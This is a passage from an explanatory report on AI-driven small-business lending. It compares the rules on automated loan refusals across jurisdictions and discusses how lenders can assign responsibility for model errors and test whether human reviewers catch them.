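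Lenders must start collecting the data on 1 January 2028, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Final Section 1071 Rule* (2026). Under the statute, underwriters and officers who decide on an application should not, where feasible, see the owner's answers about race, sex and ethnicity, though an officer who has met the owner can often guess them.

### Guidance that leaves out the chatbot

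American bank supervisors also set expectations for how banks test and control their models. In April, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents that the new guidance rescinded, including a 1997 guide for examining credit-scoring models.

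The banking regulators' revised guidance on model risk management does not require banks to keep a person in the lending decision. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Banks must still operate safely and obey lending law, so an examiner can object to losses or violations that a bad model causes.

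Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the guidance covers ordinary AI models but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks themselves). At a large bank, the guidance therefore covers the tree-based model that estimates the grocer's default probability but not the language model that drafts the credit memo. Either model could mislead an officer who relies on the memo.

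### Three other approaches

The United Kingdom kept the EU's Article 22 after Brexit but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* places these safeguards in the new Article 22C.

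The new rules define a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, an account of the data regulator's draft guidance, explains that stricter conditions still apply to sensitive information such as health or religion. A lender that analyses a sole trader's bank account could find this information in payments to a clinic or a church. It may have to remove those payments before the model processes them, or have a person make the decision.

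Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets individuals ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their interests, and reject such a decision if it was made solely by automated means. A lender like MYbank, which advertises loans with no human intervention, therefore needs a way to respond to a sole trader who objects. Companies cannot use Article 24, because the law protects individuals.

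Under the Chinese banking regulator's 2020 measures on internet loans, banks must set up a manual review process to supplement automatic approval and specify what triggers it. The measures cover working-capital loans to firms as well as personal loans, so they can require a person to review a company's application. Because each bank chooses its own triggers, the measures in effect require it to have a rule for which applications go to a person.

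The Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued directions on digital lending in May 2025, and the rules for non-bank lenders now have a separate chapter on it. Legal 500 describes digital lending under the directions as "a remote and automated process", so the directions cover automated lending. Lenders must gather information about the borrower's economic circumstances before lending and keep it for audit. They may not raise a credit limit automatically unless the borrower explicitly requests it. Borrowers get a cooling-off period and someone to complain to, but the directions do not require an officer to decide on the loan.

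### One refusal, run through both systems

Suppose the grocer applies online for the $20,000 loan in December 2026. The model estimates a 17 percent default probability because deposits fell in the spring, and the lender automatically refuses the application. No employee has heard about the roadworks, and taking them into account would have lowered the estimate to 11 percent.

If the grocer is a sole trader in the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Assuming the lender can rely on the contract exception, it must let the grocer ask for a person to intervene. The grocer can also find out that the spring deposits caused the refusal and reply with the council's notice of the road closure. A reviewer with the authority to change the result would then have grounds to approve the loan, though the GDPR would not require the lender to do so. After December 2027, the lender may also have to assign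 a trained overseer and tell the grocer that it uses high-risk AI, unless the model is old or uses only business data.

If an officer reads the file, considers it properly and refuses the loan, the decision is no longer solely automated, so the grocer loses the right under Article 22 to have someone look again. A refusal by an officer who never asked about the deposits could therefore leave the grocer with fewer rights than an automatic refusal would. Under Article 86, the grocer would eventually be able to get an explanation but not a second review.

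If the grocer's limited company applies instead, the company has none of these rights. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, which cover business loans, banks should understand their automated models and guard against bias, but the guidelines give the company no right to a human decision. The owner keeps data protection rights over personal information that the lender collects. If the lender rejects the company's application because of the owner's poor personal score, the owner might argue that the score is a decision about them. SCHUFA does not settle that argument, because the person scored in that case was also the loan applicant.

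In the United States, incorporating the shop makes little difference. The grocer's sales of 9,000 dollars a month come to 108,000 dollars a year, well below the million-dollar threshold. The lender must notify the grocer of the refusal within 30 days and either give its reasons or tell the grocer of the right to ask for them. A reason such as "Deposits fell between March and May" would be specific enough to prompt the grocer to mention the roadworks. The lender may reconsider, but federal law does not require it to.

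If a sole trader's personal credit report contributes to a refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to give a separate notice that names the bureau that supplied the report and explains the right to dispute errors. An owner who only guarantees a company's loan generally doesn't count as the applicant for this purpose, and may never learn that their credit report contributed to the refusal.

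### Where a person has to decide

The table sets out what each body of law demands when a lender wants to refuse a loan automatically.

| Law | Sole trader | Limited company |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | A person must decide unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, the borrower can ask for one | No right to a human decision |
| EU AI Act, for new or significantly changed systems from December 2027 | Trained overseer, but no human decision on each loan | Not high-risk |
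| United Kingdom | Right to ask for a person; stricter rules for sensitive data | No right to a human decision |
| China | Right to reject a solely automated decision | No such right, but banks must have a manual review process for internet loans |
| United States, federal law | Reasons, but no right to a person | Reasons, but no right to a person |
| India, digital lending rules | No human decision required | No human decision required |

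The EU's default rule comes closest to requiring an officer, but its exceptions usually reduce that requirement to a right to ask for a review. If a lender automatically refuses 1,000 sole traders a year and each review costs 150 dollars, reviewing every refusal costs 150,000 dollars. If only one in ten applicants asks, the reviews cost 15,000 dollars. Many who ask may have something useful to add, such as the road closure, but applicants who do not know about the right will not use it.

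The right to ask for a human review helps applicants most when a lender automates every decision. If a lender already sends its officers every 20,000-dollar application with a default probability between 8.3 and 25 percent, an officer would have reviewed the grocer's case before the lender refused it. This lender refuses riskier applicants automatically, and a review would help them mainly if it uncovered strong evidence in their favor, such as proof that a loan on their credit record belongs to someone else.

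## Who should answer for an AI lending decision

A right to human review helps a refused applicant only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake. When the reviewer misses one, someone still has to answer for it. The lender could hold responsible the officer who signed the refusal, the people who built and approved the model, or the company that supplied the data.

### Policies that assume people catch errors

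*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some leave the final decision to a person's discretion, and some require the person's involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Organisations can get around a ban on solely automated decisions with a token signature. People with real discretion tend to override good advice and follow bad advice. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Green also objects that an organisation adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than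 making their own.

Requiring a reviewer can also make a poor algorithm easier to adopt. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers received. When critics objected, it described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that a person had to review.

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. A private bank has no obvious equivalent of public approval, but its board could demand the same evidence.

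### Blame for the nearest person

An officer may take the blame for an error even if they could not have caught it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the automated system, at the expense of the person operating it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generators, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the designers had left the reading out of the control room, and the managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble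 with a clogged pipe.

Green describes a similar response in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had chosen to use the system and admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

### What a named officer can add

There are good replies to these criticisms. A grocer who is refused a loan and knows an officer's name can call that officer about the roadworks, and the officer can press for another look at the application. Someone else should preferably handle the appeal, though, because the officer who signed the refusal has a reason to defend it.

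An officer may also have information that the model lacks. Green's criticism applies to the American loan specialists that Dreyfuss and Hoong studied, who had only the file, but less to Lu and Zhang's best-informed evaluators, because they improved on the machine.

Lenders can also test whether oversight works. Green calls the possible improvement in oversight "an open empirical question" and considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But Green says good oversight cannot make up for a system's unjust purpose. If a lender used a model to find owners desperate enough to accept a ruinous interest rate, careful reviewers would only help it find them more accurately.

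Tian Lu, one of the researchers behind the field experiments on microloans, told ASU News that accountability rests with the entire decision-making system. Lu wants lenders to define who has the authority to decide, set rules for overrides, and regularly review how both affect bad approvals and wrong rejections. This avoids blaming only the officer, but the lender still has to name someone responsible for each part of the system, because only people can lose a bonus or explain a decision to a regulator.

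### Three hundred refusals

Suppose a lender decides 100 applications a day and normally refuses 40. Its 20 officers each sign five decisions a day alongside their other work. The lender's supplier of bank-account data changes its file format, and the lender's system stops counting some shops' card deposits. The model now estimates these shops' probability of default at 20 percent instead of 9 percent and recommends refusing them. This adds 20 refusals a day for 15 working days, and the officers sign all 300 additional refusals.

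If each applicant wanted 20,000 dollars on the grocer's terms, the lender gave up an expected 740 dollars per loan, or 222,000 dollars in total. The 300 owners went without credit because of a fault unrelated to their businesses.

Each officer's refusals rise from about two a day to three, which an officer could easily attribute to chance. The lender's total rises from 40 to 60, but chance alone would seldom take it above 50, so anyone watching the total could suspect a fault on the first day.

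An officer could still have caught an individual mistake by asking the grocer why deposits had fallen, since the grocer would have said they had not. But an officer who had only the faulty figures was much like the operators at Three Mile Island, who relied on misleading instrument readings.

The table sets out what each party could have known and done.

| Who answers | Information about the fault | Power to correct it | Incentive to look for it |
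|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | One extra refusal a day, and the applicant's own account if the officer asks | Can question individual refusals but not repair the data or stop the model | Weak if the lender judges officers by defaults, because refused applicants cannot default |
| Model owner and senior managers | Daily refusals and the incoming data | Can stop the model and reopen all 300 cases | Weak unless their evaluation counts wrong rejections |
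| Vendor | The change of format, and any trouble at other clients | Can repair the data but not reopen a refusal | Weak unless the contract makes it pay |

### If the officer answers for each loan

Holding the officer responsible for every decision makes most sense when the officer has met the borrower and is free to approve or refuse the loan. It discourages favours and gives the officer a reason to check what the borrower says.

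In the case of the faulty data, holding the loan officers responsible divides the blame for one mistake among 20 people, with 15 refusals each. Disciplining them would not restore the missing deposits. It could also make them worse at their jobs. A mistake that the model shared is easier to defend than one an officer made alone, so an officer who fears blame would override the model less often, even with good reason.

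### If managers answer for the system

Under another arrangement, loan officers answer for their decisions to override the AI. A model owner, the employee in charge of the model's data, testing and performance, answers for the system along with the senior managers who approved its use.

The model-risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies issued in April 2026 supports much of this. It recommends specifying who is responsible for each stage of a model's life, from development to monitoring. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. A junior analyst who notices the missing deposits but cannot get a meeting with the head of lending lacks that standing.

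The model owner would have to explain why nobody was monitoring the deposits or the refusals, and the senior managers why they had put the model into use without such checks. They could also contact the 300 applicants and reassess them on correct data, which no officer could do alone.

If officers answer only for overrides, an officer who always agrees with the model can never be at fault. Officers should also answer for carrying out the checks they had the time and information to do. If the procedure told them to compare the model's deposit figures with the applicant's own bank statements, those who skipped that step share the responsibility. If they had four minutes and no statements, the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the procedure.

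Managers may be tempted to choose easy tests and report flattering results. The Federal Reserve's guidance warns of conflicts of interest between the people who develop a model and those who validate it, and describes internal audit as a check on whether the whole process is rigorous.

### If the vendor shares the liability

The data company knew about the format change before anyone at the lender did. A contract that required it to give notice, and to pay for losses if it failed to, would give it a reason to tell the lender.

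But the vendor may have far less to gain from the contract than the lender has to lose. If the vendor charges five dollars per application, the 1,500 applications in those 15 days bring in 7,500 dollars, about one-thirtieth of the lender's lost profit. The vendor will probably insist on a cap on its liability or charge more to cover the risk. It may also argue that it announced the change and the lender failed to update its software. And a payment to the lender would not help the grocer.

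In September 2026, American regulators proposed new guidance on banks' dealings with outside companies. Banks would remain liable for what their vendors do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

In this case, the lender's managers should answer for all 300 refusals and put them right, then recover what they can from the vendor. The loan officers should answer only for checks they could have made and did not. The managers should bear the main responsibility because they could see the pattern and stop it.

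### Telling a review from a signature

A lender can hold officers responsible for their checks only if it knows whether they made them. In an eight-hour day, an officer can do 16 half-hour reviews or 120 four-minute ones. Four minutes is enough to read a credit memo, but rarely enough to call the applicant and compare the answer with the bank statements. A manager who gives an officer 120 files a day leaves too little time to review most of them properly, even if the lender's policy requires it.

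The length of time a file is open can be misleading, since an officer may leave it open over lunch. A better record shows which documents the officer opened, whom they called, and what new facts emerged.

If the lender assigns applications at random, override rates can help a manager decide whether to examine an officer's work or the model. Suppose officers override the model in 10 percent of cases. An officer who overrode at that rate would have about a 0.5 percent chance of making no overrides in 50 files, so the manager should look at how an officer with no overrides works. If every officer's rate jumps in the same week, the manager should look at the model.

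Requiring loan officers to override an algorithm at some minimum rate would be a mistake. Green notes that some guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is in effect automated. But an officer can meet a quota by overriding at random, which would mostly make decisions worse. In Green's view, if an algorithm needs a significant number of overrides before anyone trusts it, the remedy is to improve it or stop using it.

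The lender also needs to know whether the overrides were right. Repayment eventually shows this for approvals but not for refusals. To check refusals, the lender can take some of the files that an officer refused against the model's advice and give them to a second officer who does not know about the first decision. Agreement would not prove the refusals were right, but frequent disagreement would suggest that the decisions depended on which officer got the file.

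### Files with a known mistake

Planted test files measure more directly whether officers notice errors. The lender takes old applications and changes one fact in each, for instance by removing the card deposits or adding someone else's loan. It runs the model on the altered data but leaves the correct bank statement in the file, so a careful officer can find the discrepancy. It then mixes these files into the officers' normal work and makes sure no decision on them takes effect. Officers should know that the lender plants test files, but not which ones they are.

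If officers catch 10 of 40 known errors, the detection rate is 25 percent. With so few files, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 40 percent. Catching 40 of 160 would narrow it to between 19 and 32 percent. If 20 officers share 40 files, each reviews only two, so a lender can learn a lot about the procedure from the result but almost nothing about any one officer.

The lender also has to plant error-free files, because an officer who objected to every recommendation would catch all 40 mistakes. If officers challenge 10 of 40 faulty files and 10 of 40 sound ones, they have shown no ability to tell the two kinds apart.

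A detection rate of 25 percent lets three in four one-off mistakes through, but it is much better protection against a fault that repeats. If officers had an independent 25 percent chance of spotting each of the 20 faulty files on the first day, the chance of at least one catch would be 99.7 percent. The officer who finds the fault then has to tell someone who will look for it in other files, or the lender will correct one refusal and let the others stand.

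The officers in the example caught none of the 300 errors. Even with a 1 percent chance of catching each error, they would have had a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, so they probably could not see this fault or were not looking for it. To help find out which, the lender could plant files with known errors and give a randomly chosen half of its officers more time and the applicants' bank statements. If that group caught 20 of 40 errors and the others caught 10 of 40, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the lender would know that its procedure was part of the problem.

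Tests that plant errors in loan files cover only the kinds of error the lender thought of. They also cannot measure what an officer learns by visiting a shop, because an altered file has no matching shop to visit.

### Someone who can stop the model

A loan officer's warning achieves little if nobody has the authority to act on it. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights notes that a model can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone sees the pattern, and argues that the authority to shut the model off must therefore be in place before an incident.

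The lender in the example could require the model owner to check the data whenever refusals exceed 50 in a day. If the normal refusal rate is steady at 40 percent, this rule would cause about four false alarms a year, and it would very probably have caught the missing deposits on the first day. The owner needs a deputy for holidays and permission to pause the model without asking a sales manager who is paid for loan volume.

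The lender also needs enough officers to take over from the model. One officer can sign 120 files a day at four minutes each, but reviewing the same files for half an hour each would take 60 hours. A lender that has cut its staff to one officer cannot stop the model for long without stopping most of its lending.

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 American banking professionals which part of responding to an AI failure their institution was least prepared for. About 38 percent chose reporting the failure to regulators, and 34 percent chose procedures for switching off a model. Each person named only the weakest area, so the answers do not show how many banks lack a procedure for switching off a model.

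### What lenders did in 2025 and 2026

Lenders have often adopted AI faster than they have changed their rules, as PYMNTS reported in October 2026. A credit policy written before a bank used AI to draft loan memos may specify who signs a memo but not who answers for a false statement the software put in it.

Surveys find similar gaps in planning and testing. In a Wolters Kluwer (2026) survey of 148 financial institutions, about 32 percent had put AI or machine learning into use, but only 12 percent called their strategy well defined and resourced. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), based on responses from 950 business executives, found that bank executives were more likely than those in any other industry surveyed to say their AI controls were untested.

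Banks nevertheless expect to delegate more. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) describes research by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft in which 76 percent of banks expected AI to act autonomously, but their governance was not keeping pace. SAS and Microsoft sell AI, and Wolters Kluwer and Grant Thornton sell help with compliance, so all four have an interest in drawing attention to the gap. These surveys also cover banking in general, not only small-business loans.

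In the Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 professionals, 34 percent chose automation bias as the greatest human risk, 27 percent chose misaligned incentives, and 21 percent chose a lack of skills. If the respondents are right, training alone will not fix the problem, and lenders will also have to change workloads and pay.

Supervisors have begun to ask for more detail. American Banker's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state supervisors, who oversee about 79 percent of American banks, published tiers of risk and lists of questions for examiners to ask about AI and documents to request. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, said that the federal agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, which their April guidance leaves out.

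### Small banks and their vendors

A small bank may have nobody who can do the work of a model owner, even if someone holds the title. In Wolf & Company's *Survey Results* (2026), half of the community banks were concerned about limited in-house expertise, 40 percent were concerned about the risks of vendors' AI, and 35 percent cited a lack of governance or of an operating model as a potential challenge. The published percentages for these concerns are all multiples of five, which may mean the sample was very small.

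Regulators have reduced what they expect of community banks. The OCC's *Bulletin 2025-26* (2025) says that these banks need not validate their models every year. It also says that the OCC will not criticise a bank solely for how often or how broadly it validates a model, if the bank's choice was reasonable for its risks. Less validation saves money, but an error in a vendor's product could last longer if only the bank is checking.

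The vendor may not make checking easy. In September 2026 American regulators proposed closer supervision of core service providers, the companies that run many banks' basic account systems. Campbell (2026) reports in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that the regulators said these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their efforts to investigate a product before buying it.

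The proposed guidance on outside companies would give banks more freedom in managing vendors. Morrison Foerster notes that the proposal drops the 2023 guidance's detailed lists of considerations for negotiating contracts and monitoring vendors. The proposal also accepts that a bank may work with a technology company that cannot share everything the bank asks for, if other factors make up for it. The agencies later extended the comment period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

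A fault is harder to detect when a lender handles few applications. Suppose a bank receives ten applications a week and normally refuses four, and a data fault raises that to six. The bank would need about 24 applications, or two and a half weeks, to distinguish the extra refusals from chance. A vendor that serves 200 such banks handles 400 applications a day and would see refusals rise from 160 to 240 on the first day. The case for making the vendor monitor results across its clients, and pay if it fails to warn them, is therefore stronger when the lenders are smaller.

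Loan officers at a small bank may notice problems that can't be seen in its statistics. For example, an officer who saw a busy shop last week should question why the model's data show a collapse in its sales. The bank needs a contact at the vendor who will investigate the discrepancy, and the right to make lending decisions without the model in the meantime.

The bank's contract with the vendor should also require notice before the vendor changes the data or the model, a record of the data behind each recommendation, and permission to test the product. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies recognise in their April guidance that a vendor may withhold its code and methods, but recommend that banks compare the model's results with actual outcomes. A small bank can at least take 20 recent applications and check the vendor's figures against the applicants' own statements.

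Banks can also share the work. The proposed guidance says they may join a consortium to manage the risks of outside companies. If 20 small banks that use the same product each planted eight altered files, together they would have the 160 needed to estimate the detection rate fairly precisely. At half an hour per file, the test would take four hours of officers' time at each bank.
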